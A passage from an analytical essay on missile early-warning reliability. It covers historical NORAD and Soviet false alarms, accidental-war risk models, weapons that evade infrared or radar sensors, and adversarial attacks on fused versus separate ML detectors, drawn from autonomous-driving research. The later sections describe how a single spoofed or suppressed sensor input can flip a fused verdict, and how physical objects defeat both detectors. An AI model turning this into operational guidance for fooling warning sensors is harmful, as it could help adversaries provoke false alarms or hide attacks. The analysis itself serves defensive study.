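By Marsh's account, a second type of sensor confirmed none of NORAD's false alarms in these seven years. This is encouraging, but it barely distinguishes full independence between the sensors' errors from a correlation that would make double false alarms seventeen times as common. If each of the 17,796 routine conferences counts as one chance for a double error, then at the invented error rates we would expect 0.2 double false alarms over the period with independent errors, and three with a correlation of 0.05.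 A count of zero is likely in the first case, but it would still happen about one time in twenty in the second.

### Five false alarms

The best-known false alarms are useful for finding where errors arise. On October 5, 1960, the NORAD warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, explains that a radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave. The echoes were real, so the fault lay in the rule for interpreting one sensor's data. Staff quickly understood that the report was false, but they must have done so without a second type of sensor, because the United States had no infrared warning satellites in service yet. A satellite looking for rocket plumes would very probably have contradicted the radar.

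In the Soviet alarm of 1983, satellite sensors registered reflected sunlight as the launch of intercontinental missiles, as Barrett writes, so the check meant to separate glare from plumes had failed. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said he had doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles, and the ground radars did not confirm one. Barrett and colleagues rank the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. Dual phenomenology should catch errors like this one and the one at Thule, because sunlight on clouds does not produce a missile's radar echo and the moon does not produce an exhaust plume that a satellite could detect.

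The NORAD alarm of November 9, 1979, came from a simulated attack, not from the sensors. Borning attributes it to someone mistakenly connecting a test tape of simulated attack data to the operational system. The cause is less clear in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which says that software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test and "inexplicably" moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The false attack appeared at the same time on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

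Both sensor streams depended on keeping test data separate from live data, and that check failed here. Requiring both sensors to agree on the screens might not have helped, because a realistic simulation would presumably include matching satellite and radar reports. Checking the sensors themselves exposed the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, radar sites told the warning center that they were not detecting an attack, and low tension between the superpowers had made officers skeptical from the start. A separate account by the same organization says that satellite data also failed to confirm any missiles. The alert lasted six minutes.

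Borning traces the June 1980 fault further downstream, to a failed chip in a computer that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. To test the links, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as real attack warnings, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros, and the messages lacked a standard error check that would have caught the change. Early on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more, then none, then intercontinental missiles. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines.

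The officers doubted the warning because NORAD itself had no sign of an attack, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different information. They canceled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. NORAD left the equipment running to see whether the fault would recur, and it did on June 6. That time officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memorandum of the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

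One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. saying that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when his military assistant called back to say that other warning systems were not reporting launches. This comparison with independent sensors ended the alarm. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The figure of 2,200 would fit the June date, since the Archive itself describes the June fault as replacing some zeros with twos.

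The fifth case involved no malfunction. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that apparently looked on Russian radar like a submarine-launched missile. The radar correctly detected a rocket, and the error was in judging its purpose. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference at which leaders decided not to retaliate, which would make it the most serious of the five. Barrett suggests that a single rocket got this much attention because Russian officials feared a high-altitude nuclear burst that would disable electronics across the country. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected a real plume, so a second sensor would probably have strengthened the alarm at first.

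No natural event caused errors in both infrared and radar in any of the five cases, which is some evidence that the correlation between their errors is low. But two of the five, in 1979 and 1980, arose in computers and communication links that carried data from both sensors. ρ doesn't capture these cases because it describes only sensor errors, and here the displays were wrong although the sensors were right. If such a shared fault produces a false alarm in one event out of 100,000, it doubles the example's false-alarm rate under the both-sensors rule, however independent the sensors are.

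Both shared faults left signs that a deliberate attacker could avoid. In June 1980 the displays contradicted one another because a broken chip was changing digits. An intruder who could alter the same messages would send every command post the same plausible numbers. The officers could then protect themselves only by contacting the sensor sites over links that the intruder did not control.

Five cases are a small and biased sample. Blair reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, according to the National Security Archive. Barrett and colleagues write that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. A double false alarm that officers resolved quickly might never have become public.

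### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have used the conference data to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a war. Their estimates range from negligible to alarming, mostly because the researchers assumed different rules for acting on a warning.

Marsh compared two launch policies that closely match the two rules. Launch-on-warning permits retaliation when only one family of sensors has reported, while launch-under-attack requires reports from two. From the six threat assessment conferences, she estimated a rate of one false alarm a year. Under launch-on-warning, the average wait for an accidental war could therefore be as short as one year, if the president retaliated each time.

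For launch-under-attack, she calculated the chance that a second, unrelated false alarm would follow the first closely enough to confirm it. She allowed 27 minutes, the flight time of an intercontinental missile less the three minutes needed to launch in response. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the probability is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.000051, and the average wait is 19,467 years. She described this wait as a lower bound, because the two alarms would also have to come from different sensor families and roughly agree on the missiles' launch and impact points.

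The estimated wait is a lower bound only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred came from a cause that affected both sensor families, the wait would fall to about a century, and almost all of the remaining risk would come from that shared cause. The test-data failure of 1979 shows that shared causes exist, and Marsh included it among the alarms she used to calculate her rate. She acknowledged that sabotage would shorten the wait but did not estimate by how much.

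Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that short-flight missiles would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless a country adopted launch-on-warning, and that both superpowers believed a serious crisis would force them to adopt it. Assuming that posture, they used NORAD's data to estimate that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. They did not estimate how often crises happen, so this figure is not an annual probability of war.

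A rough calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. Barrett and colleagues later took three and a half minutes as the most likely average time to resolve a display conference, based partly on work by Wallace's group. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the share still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). At the 1983 rate, a thirty-day crisis would contain about 21 display conferences. With twenty minutes to decide, as for an intercontinental attack, about 0.3 percent of conferences would run past the deadline, or 0.07 per crisis. With three and a quarter minutes, as for missiles from a nearby submarine, about 40 percent would run over, or about eight per crisis. The danger in this approach comes from very short deadlines and from treating an unresolved report as a reason to launch.

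Marsh criticized an earlier simulation by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference as a false alarm, although NORAD resolved most of them routinely. She also criticized it for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve. Her criticism is fair for peacetime, but it is weaker for a crisis if Blair is right that NORAD was prepared at such times to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

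The most complete public model is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013). They assumed that the United States and Russia require warnings from two families of sensors in calm periods and from one in a crisis. In the model, false alarms arrive at random, at the rates Marsh recorded for 1977 to 1983. They set the most likely annual chance of a crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis at 2%, and assumed such a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They gave each uncertain input a range and ran the model 10,000 times.

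The median annual probability that either country would launch in response to a false alarm was 0.009, and the mean was 0.02. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 0.0002 to 0.07. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.003. In the main version of the model, crises occupy far less than 1 percent of the time but contribute about half of the risk, partly because a single unresolved report can reach the leadership during a crisis.

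Deadlines mattered here too. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts gave officers more time to resolve a report, which lowered the median from 0.009 to 0.003.

These probabilities rest on little data. No leader is known to have launched in response to a false warning, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume how likely that would be. For a crisis, they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. They also assumed that a second sensor had corroborated the reports behind the historical threat assessment conferences. This assumption conflicts with Marsh's account and may make the model overestimate the risk in calm periods. They recommend giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. The absence of a war between 1975 and 2012 is a weak check on the estimates, since by their calculation it would rule out only annual probabilities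 above 0.08 at 95 percent confidence.

None of these models includes a spoofer who studies the warning system. Barrett and colleagues come closest, by modeling a nuclear terrorist attack that might resemble a strike by the other superpower. They estimated that such attacks would cause a serious false warning at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, against 0.01 for ordinary errors. But they assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis. They acknowledged that this may be untrue and that an intelligent adversary could make the probability higher.

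## Attacks that one of the two sensors cannot see

An adversary who plans ahead may not need to deceive either sensor, because it can choose a weapon or route that one of them is badly placed to detect. The second report then comes too late or never comes, even if both sensors are working perfectly. In such cases, error rates like those in the earlier example matter less than the physics and geometry that determine what each sensor can detect and when.

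### Two signals from one missile

The satellite detects the booster's exhaust, while the radar usually detects the warhead. The strength of the radar echo depends on the warhead's size and shape and on the radar's frequency. A change that hides a missile from one sensor, such as making the engine burn dimmer or reshaping the warhead to weaken its echo, therefore does not necessarily hide it from the other.

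The two kinds of detector also use different features. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a lecture on Russian early warning, describes how data is processed for the Defense Support Program (DSP), the American infrared satellites that came before SBIRS. More than 6,000 detector cells sweep the earth every ten seconds. Each covers an area small enough that sunlight reflected from the clouds there does not drown out a plume. The satellite discards all but about 22,000 of the 34 million samples it collects each second. Software on the ground then compares successive sweeps to remove the background, and checks whether the remaining points line up in space and time as a moving missile would. It compares the track's brightness and position over time with the signals of known missiles, and estimates the missile's type, launch point and heading.

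A missile whose plume brightened and faded in an unfamiliar way might not match any of those signals well. The unfamiliar pattern would not affect a radar, which does not detect heat.

This independence has limits, because both signals come from one object on one path. An attacker who changes the path can affect both sensors at once, though the change may make the vehicle harder for one to detect and easier for the other. For example, flying low inside the atmosphere keeps a vehicle out of a radar's view but heats its surface. The signals also come from different parts of the flight, so if the vehicle turns after the satellite loses it, the warning teams may not be able to tell whether a later radar echo belongs to the same launch.

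### How far away a radar can detect something

A ground radar can't detect anything below its horizon. When an object first comes into view, the line from the radar to the object just grazes the ground at the radar, so it makes a right angle with the earth's radius *R*. An object at altitude *h* is *R* + *h* from the earth's center. By Pythagoras, the distance *d* from the radar satisfies *d*² = (*R* + *h*)² − *R*², which simplifies to

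*d* = √(*h*(2*R* + *h*))

If *R* is 6,371 kilometers and we ignore the slight bending of radio waves in the air, a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers is visible from about 3,700 kilometers away, while an object at 30 kilometers is visible from only about 620 kilometers away.

Dividing an object's distance when the radar first detects it by its speed gives a rough estimate of the time left before it arrives, assuming the target is next to the radar. The glider speeds below come from a published flight model, and the other figures are round numbers for illustration.

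| Object | Altitude | Speed | First visible at | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider early in its glide | 50 km | 6 km/s | 800 km | 2.2 minutes |
| Glider late in its glide | 30 km | 2.2 km/s | 620 km | 4.7 minutes |
| Weapon in low orbit | 200 km | 7.8 km/s | 1,600 km | 3.4 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 0.1 km | 0.25 km/s | 36 km | 2.4 minutes |

In Blair's timeline for an ordinary intercontinental attack, the radars report twelve to twenty minutes before the warheads land, but this interval is less than five minutes for every object in the table.

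A radar far in front of the target gives more notice. If a glider aimed at the central United States passed within a few hundred kilometers of the radar in Greenland, that radar could confirm the satellite report well before impact. But the radars' locations are public, and a vehicle that can turn can avoid some of the radars, though turning reduces its speed and range.

### Gliders

Like a ballistic missile, a boost-glide weapon starts out on a large rocket. The rocket releases an unpowered vehicle that reenters the upper atmosphere and glides to its target, turning along the way if necessary. Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated such a flight in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, using data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. Their vehicle begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometers from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 kilometers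 and a speed of 6.1 kilometers per second. Air resistance slows it from then on.

By a rough calculation from their drag figures, another 5,000 kilometers of gliding takes about sixteen minutes and slows the glider to about 4 kilometers per second. A radar next to the target would first detect the glider around minute twenty-three, about three minutes before impact. On Blair's schedule, the president has to choose by about minute seventeen. The satellites would have reported the booster's plume in the first minutes, but the radar would confirm the attack about six minutes too late to affect the decision.

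Analysts agree that the satellites would detect the launch but disagree about what they could detect afterward. The Mitchell Institute (2022), which promotes American air and space power, argued in a policy paper that SBIRS cannot detect or track a glider after it separates from its booster because the glider gives off too little heat. Tracy and Wright calculated that friction would keep much of the glider's surface well above 1,000 kelvin for most of its flight, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below 300 kelvin.

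They compared this heat with estimates of the minimum that satellite sensors can detect. DSP satellites routinely detected Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, which suggests a threshold of about 20 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of how much radiation a source sends in a given direction). A glider starting at 6 kilometers per second would stay above this threshold for nineteen minutes, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. For SBIRS, they used a threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian in a wider band of wavelengths, and the glider exceeded it for nearly the whole glide.

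Tracy and Wright have the better evidence that satellites can detect a glider. Their calculated temperatures and brightness closely match those of a separate research group. The main weakness is that the real sensitivity of SBIRS is secret, so they took their threshold from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical sensor with similar features. They also assumed a satellite directly overhead. A geostationary satellite views the far north at a steep slant, which could make the glider look brighter or dimmer depending on how much of its hot surface faces the sensor.

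The Mitchell Institute's case is stronger on tracking. Its paper points out that SBIRS was never meant to follow maneuvering vehicles continuously, and also makes a milder claim about detection, that a glider's heat "might not" be intense enough. An interceptor needs an accurate, unbroken track, but a warning officer needs much less. Even intermittent detections of something moving toward North America at several kilometers a second would rule out sunlight, fires and most other harmless causes. They would be good evidence of an attack, though all of it would come from heat sensors.

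In Tracy and Wright's model, the glider becomes too dim for the SBIRS satellites to detect at an altitude of about 26 kilometers. It can then travel at most another 400 kilometers, and a radar near the target could detect it from about 580 kilometers away. The radar could therefore take over tracking from the satellites with little or no gap, but both would observe the glider at the same time only briefly, near the end of its flight.

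The same difference between tracking and confirmation helps explain conflicting claims about warning time. Hays (2025), in *Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space*, writes that gliders and missiles on low trajectories can cut warning to less than ten minutes. Tracy and Wright found that at intercontinental range a glider arrives only modestly sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc, and later than one on a low trajectory. They concluded that gliders were unlikely to shorten response time much. This is reasonable if leaders are willing to act on infrared reports alone, but if they wait for radar, a glider may leave them only a few minutes.

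### Research on learned avoidance

Gliders also provide a public example of Chinese researchers using machine learning against American defenses. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026), published in August by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, mostly discusses one 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The Nanjing researchers proposed deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The network would calculate steering commands in flight so that a glider could dodge interceptors without relying on maneuvers programmed before launch.

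Osborn doubts that China has put the method into a weapon. He notes that neural networks may be unreliable in this role and that Chinese state media, which have praised the DF-17 glider's ability to penetrate defenses, may exaggerate.

The paper shows that at least one Chinese group is interested in training a weapon against a model of the defense it will face, and someone studying a warning detector could use the same general approach. But the network's task is to make an interceptor miss the glider, and the defender already knows about the attack by the time it launches an interceptor. The network does not have to find a blind spot or make any detector return a verdict of "no attack". Osborn sometimes describes the research as also helping gliders evade radar, but the passages he quotes are about guidance against interceptors. Neither his paper nor those passages describe an attack on a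 warning detector.

### Fractional orbits and cruise missiles

A fractional orbital weapon goes into orbit and brakes before completing a full circuit, so it can approach from almost any direction. According to Hays, the Soviet Union began testing one in 1966 and deployed it in 1969. It made at least twenty test flights, some of which demonstrated routes over the South Pole that would have bypassed American warning radars. The weapon was inaccurate, and the SALT II arms-control agreement prohibited such systems. Interest revived after a 2021 test, attributed to China, the first known to combine a fractional orbit with a glider. Hays notes that the intent behind the test was denied.

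An infrared satellite would detect the launch because it requires a large rocket, but the rocket's purpose would be hard to determine because countries also launch satellites into orbit this way. Radars facing north would not detect an attack along the southern route, and a radar that happened to face the right way would have about three and a half minutes to detect it.

The warning teams would have much more time than with a glider. At orbital speed, the southern route from Russia takes more than an hour, during which radars that track satellites might determine the orbit. That would give the teams a second physical measurement of the object. Until the object braked, though, even complete agreement between the two sensors about its position would not prove that it was a weapon.

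Low-flying cruise missiles are harder because both sensors may miss them. According to the Mitchell Institute, current satellites cannot detect their weak heat signatures, and the missiles can fly below a radar's horizon. A ground radar can first detect a cruise missile flying at 100 meters when it is about 36 kilometers away. Infrared and radar are still physically independent, but the missile's small engine and low path let it evade both. Switching to an either-sensor rule would not help when neither sensor detects the missile.

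A cruise missile takes hours to cross an ocean, so the danger comes mainly from submarines or aircraft that launch it closer to its target. The United States would then need another source of warning. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Space Force's fiscal 2027 budget request includes more money for a project to track aircraft from space, which might eventually help with cruise missiles too.

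### When one sensor is gone

An attacker can also disable one of the sensors. The Mitchell Institute warns that China and Russia are fielding anti-satellite weapons, and that American warning satellites are undefended and follow predictable orbits. If the infrared satellites covering a launch area were disabled, radars would still detect ordinary ballistic warheads ten to fifteen minutes after launch, which is late but may leave time for a decision. There would be no warning of a glider until the last few minutes of its flight. No second sensor could confirm the radar report. However, officers would know that they had lost their satellites, and Blair said NORAD was prepared to treat such a loss in a crisis as a sign of attack.

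A country may have very little time to respond if it has only radar warning. Postol estimated that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an attack by American submarine-launched missiles. By his figures, launching a response takes seven to thirteen minutes, from tracking the incoming missiles to getting Russia's own missiles a safe distance from their silos, leaving about a minute at best.

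He argued in 2022 that Russia's newest warning satellites do not solve this problem because, judging by their orbits, they still look toward the edge of the earth, where a rising rocket stands out against dark space, rather than down at the whole surface. In a reply that he reproduces, three Russian experts said the new satellites would allow Russia to detect a nuclear attack in time.

A nuclear explosion at high altitude can disable a radar without damaging it. X-rays from the explosion strip electrons from air molecules 60 to 80 kilometers up, and the resulting layer absorbs radio waves. In July 1962, the United States' Starfish test exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometers above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Postol says that after such an explosion, a radar could not detect anything in the sky behind the explosion for tens of minutes. He considers Russia's radars highly vulnerable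 because of their low frequencies. Their designers chose those frequencies to get the strongest possible echo from a warhead, accepting a greater risk of blackout in exchange for longer range.

The satellites would probably have reported launches before the nuclear explosion in space, but radar could not confirm them afterward. This attack would be more useful for concealing the number of warheads and their targets than for hiding a war, since the explosion would be strong evidence that one had begun.

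### More infrared satellites

The Space Force plans to fill many of these gaps with infrared satellites in lower orbits. A telescope 1,000 kilometers from a glider receives about 1,300 times as much of its heat as the same telescope would in geostationary orbit, although satellites in large constellations carry smaller telescopes. Many satellites together could track a glider from launch to its final approach, and an attacker would have to disable more of them to open a gap. If the satellites work as planned, they should solve much of the tracking problem that the Mitchell Institute describes.

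As of mid-October 2026, most of this network was not in orbit. The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, is building the low-orbit constellation in batches called tranches. Tranche 1 will have 126 communications satellites and 28 missile-tracking satellites. The fourth of ten planned launches brought the number in orbit to 84, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. All 84 were communications satellites, which can relay warning data but add no infrared coverage. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency* (2026) confirms the satellite type for the first three launches. The agency expects the tranche to provide its first military capability in 2027. Two prototype tracking satellites from a separate program are already in orbit, according to Osborn.

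Later tranches are at earlier stages. In January, Oxford (2026) reported in *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures* that Sierra Space had built the frames for nine of the 54 tracking satellites in Tranche 2. By September, L3Harris had completed a preliminary design review for 18 Tranche 3 satellites, according to Aviation Week's *L3Harris Completes Initial Design For SDA Tranche 3 Tracking Sats*.

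The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, doubts that the low-orbit system will arrive on time. Its *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Pentagon had overestimated the readiness of critical parts and had no schedule for the system as a whole. Each tranche needs replacing about five years after launch, so a long delay could leave gaps even after the constellation is complete. An earlier GAO review, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that because contractors' laser links differ, tracking data might have to be processed on the ground and sent back up for distribution, which could delay warnings. The magazine also reported that satellites in medium orbit, between the low constellation and geostationary orbit, would start launching in late 2026 or early 2027.

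The new generation will begin with two satellites in geostationary orbit. RTX (2026), which makes their infrared sensors, said in April that the first satellite was complete, but there seems to have been no public report of its launch since. The Space Force wants to cancel two more satellites intended to watch the Arctic, arguing that satellites in lower orbits will provide the necessary coverage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. Breaking Defense reports that when the service tried to end their funding the year before, Congress restored $436 million. Existing law forbids canceling the program, according to the legislative website Legis1. If the cancellation goes ahead, coverage of the shortest route from Russia will depend on satellites that the United States has mostly not launched.

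Radar confirmation will still be needed when the network is finished. A stereo view from two infrared satellites would catch some errors that a single satellite would miss. Sunlight reflected from a cloud toward one satellite, as in the Soviet alarm of 1983, will usually miss a satellite at a different angle. A stereo view also makes spoofing harder, since a false source has to be hot and move like a missile.

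A convincing false plume might still fool both satellites, and a vehicle that gives off very little heat will be faint from every direction. If all the satellites in a constellation send their data to the same learned detector, they share its blind spots, however many viewpoints they provide. Adding satellites reduces errors that depend on the angle of view or on a fault in one sensor, but does much less about errors that come from the physics of infrared or from the software that interprets it.

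Two infrared satellites use the same kind of sensor, so under the rule Marsh described, their agreement would not justify high confidence. But radar cannot confirm a glider until late in its flight, so officers may be tempted to count agreement between satellites in high and low orbits as the second source. That would give them an answer in time, but an adversary could then cause a confirmed false alarm, or prevent a real alarm, by deceiving infrared sensors alone.

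## Separate verdicts and fused verdicts

More satellites and radars give officers more data to compare in a few minutes, which is a reason to have one program combine heat and radar echoes into a single answer. Depending on how the program combines the data, an adversary might be able to change that answer by deceiving only one sensor.

### Three ways to combine sensors

Much of the public research on combining sensors concerns self-driving cars, which pair cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving sensors, distinguishes systems that merge raw data, systems that merge finished detections, and systems that merge data at a stage in between.

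Raw-data fusion combines the measurements before any model interprets them. Software aligns them in time and space, for example by projecting lidar points onto a camera image, and one model then searches the combined input and returns one verdict. A missile-warning version could put satellite readings and radar echoes on a common map, though it would have to store the satellite track for several minutes until a radar detected something. An adversary has to move the combined input across a single decision boundary, and changing one sensor's data may be enough. The operator can't trace the verdict to a sensor, because no part of the model assessed either sensor's data alone.

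In feature fusion, a separate network reduces each sensor's data to features, which in a warning system might represent how a plume's brightness changes or how fast an object is moving. Another network combines the features into a verdict, so the adversary still has only one final decision boundary to cross. An operator can look at each sensor's features, but learned features are usually long lists of unlabeled numbers. Engineers could rerun the model with one sensor's features blanked out to see whether the verdict changes, but a model that never trained on missing data may respond unpredictably.

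With separate verdicts, each sensor's own detector reports an attack or no attack, and a written rule or a person compares the reports. To change the outcome, the adversary has to alter enough of the reports or interfere with the comparison. The operator can see which sensor reported what. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that written rules are easier to debug and interpret than a neural network, and that engineers can build safety requirements into them. Both open-source driving systems they studied, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, combine sensors this way.

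The common label "late fusion" can make it unclear whether a system gives separate verdicts or a fused one. Some late-fusion systems produce a fused verdict by averaging the detectors' scores or passing them to another network. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) classifies independent detectors separately from late fusion.

An invented example shows what an adversary gains from fusion. Suppose each sensor scores an event from 0 to 10 for how closely it resembles an attack. A detector that uses one sensor reports an attack if that sensor's score is at least 5, and a fused detector reports one if the two scores total at least 10.

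| Event | Infrared score | Radar score | Fused verdict | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack with a dim plume | 4 | 9 | Attack (13) | Radar reports an attack |
| Real attack, infrared suppressed | 2 | 7 | No attack (9) | Radar reports an attack |
| Harmless event | 3 | 1 | No attack (4) | Neither reports an attack |
| Harmless event, infrared spoofed | 10 | 1 | Attack (11) | Infrared reports an attack |

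The fused detector catches the dim missile because strong radar evidence makes up for weak infrared evidence. For the same reason, a spoofer can produce a false alarm through infrared alone, which the radar would have prevented under the both-sensors rule. An evader who suppresses the infrared signal also removes the radar's evidence from the final verdict, whereas separate detectors would still give officers one report of an attack.

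### How a fused model comes to lean on one sensor

Fusion is popular because it usually improves accuracy on ordinary inputs. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain this with the result from information theory that several sources together contain at least as much information about the right answer as any one of them. Some of this information is complementary, such as color from a camera and distance from lidar, and some is shared. People often expect the shared information to protect the model if one sensor fails.

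Kim and Ghosh used a simple linear model to show why it may not. Suppose the right answer is *z*₁ + *z*₂ + 10*z*₃. Only sensor 1 measures *z*₁, only sensor 2 measures *z*₂, and both measure *z*₃. A fused model has to decide how much weight to give each sensor's copy of *z*₃. If the weights are *g*₁ and *g*₂, its output is

*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *g*₁*z*₃ + *g*₂*z*₃

On clean data the two copies are identical, so every pair of weights that adds up to 10 is perfectly accurate, and training for accuracy alone does not favor 5 and 5 over 1 and 9. With weights of 1 and 9, however, an error of one unit changes the output by 9 if it is in sensor 2's copy and by only 1 if it is in sensor 1's. Ordinary testing would not reveal this imbalance. Equal weights would reduce the worst error to 5 but not eliminate it, because a bad input still changes the weighted sum.

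They then tested a neural network that detects cars in three dimensions from camera and lidar data. They scored it by average precision, which rewards finding the cars without reporting false ones and has a maximum of 100. On the easiest cases, the network scored 76.4 with clean data. Random noise in one sensor lowered the score to 47.4, while noise in the other lowered it only to about 74. The gap suggests that the network relies heavily on the first sensor, although noise in pixels can't be matched exactly to noise in distances.

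To fix this, they corrupted each sensor in turn during training and adjusted the model to reduce the larger of the two errors. This raised the worst score from 47.4 to 71.7 and left the clean score almost unchanged. On moderately difficult cases, however, the clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.1. The experiment used random noise, so its results apply more to broken sensors than to adversaries.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested deliberate attacks on a car detector with three inputs: a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. The attacker knew the whole model and could make small digital changes to one input at a time. The researchers tested a model that fused features, a model that averaged the outputs of three single-sensor networks, and a defense of their own.

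| Input attacked | Fused features | Averaged outputs | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | 90.6 |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 85.1 |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6 | 3.2 | 87.8 |
| Stereo depth map | 3.6 | 3.1 | 89.8 |

Without the defense, one corrupted input overwhelmed two good ones. Averaging did no better than fusing features, because one extreme score can outweigh two moderate scores. A majority vote would count each sensor once, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one. They also found that attacks built against a single-sensor model could transfer to the fused model, even if the attacker didn't know how the fused model combined the sensors or what the other inputs contained. An adversary with a substitute model for the infrared part of a warning system might therefore need no knowledge of the radar part.

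Their defense adds a network trained to identify which input, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The model then gives most weight to a version of the fusion step that leaves out the suspect input. The scores in the table come from adaptive attacks, so they are fairly strong evidence for this setting.

The defense would be harder to use with infrared and radar. With three inputs, two can outvote the third, but with only two, a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The method also depends on overlap between the sensors. It worked well with two depth maps of the same street, but much less well on kitchen videos, where images, motion and sound had less in common. Action-recognition accuracy on the videos was 31.4 percent on clean data and 16.8 to 22.1 percent under attack, although the undefended models had fallen to zero. A plume and a radar echo also have little in common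 beyond the missile's path and timing, which makes them good independent checks but gives a consistency network less to compare.

The most relevant recent experiment pairs radar with cameras rather than infrared. In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues reported tests of five fusion models on recorded driving data in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Two of the models detected objects and three estimated distances. The researchers simulated eight kinds of camera interference and three kinds of radar interference, always corrupting one sensor at a time.

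Strong vertical blur in the camera image lowered both object detectors' average precision by about 25 percent. In one distance model, even the weakest blur setting made the average error three and a half times as large. Radar interference did far less damage. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered the object detectors' average precision by less than 3 percent.

This apparent robustness to radar attacks also means that the radar contributed little. Zhou and colleagues explain that the camera commonly proposes objects first, and the model keeps only radar measurements that match a proposal. Radar in such a design can refine a camera detection but can't report an object that the camera missed. A warning system that used infrared tracks to decide which radar echoes to keep would have the same weakness. If an attacker hid the plume, the system would discard real radar echoes from the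 missile.

A fused warning model might well rely more on infrared than on radar. Satellites can observe many more missile tests than radars can, so the training data would probably contain more infrared examples. Only tests on the actual model could show whether it does.

### Attacks that fool both sensors

Keeping the verdicts separate does not help if one action changes both. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the shapes of traffic cones, benches and toy cars, since shape affects both camera images and lidar measurements. They tested each object against separate camera and lidar detectors, using 100 recorded driving scenes per object. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so a successful attack would defeat even the either-sensor rule.

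The attack succeeded in at least 91 percent of scenes for every combination of object and detector pair. Random changes of similar size succeeded only 8 percent of the time, so the result depended on knowing the detectors' weaknesses. The attackers had full knowledge of the models, but objects designed for one pair still fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time.

Physical tests gave similar results on a smaller scale. A car's lidar missed a printed cube in 107 of 108 frames, and both sensors missed a miniature cone in 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 trials and the normal cone in none. The researchers did not attack a real moving car or test radar or neural-network fusion. The best defense they tried lowered the attack success rate only to 66 percent, against attacks not adapted to it.

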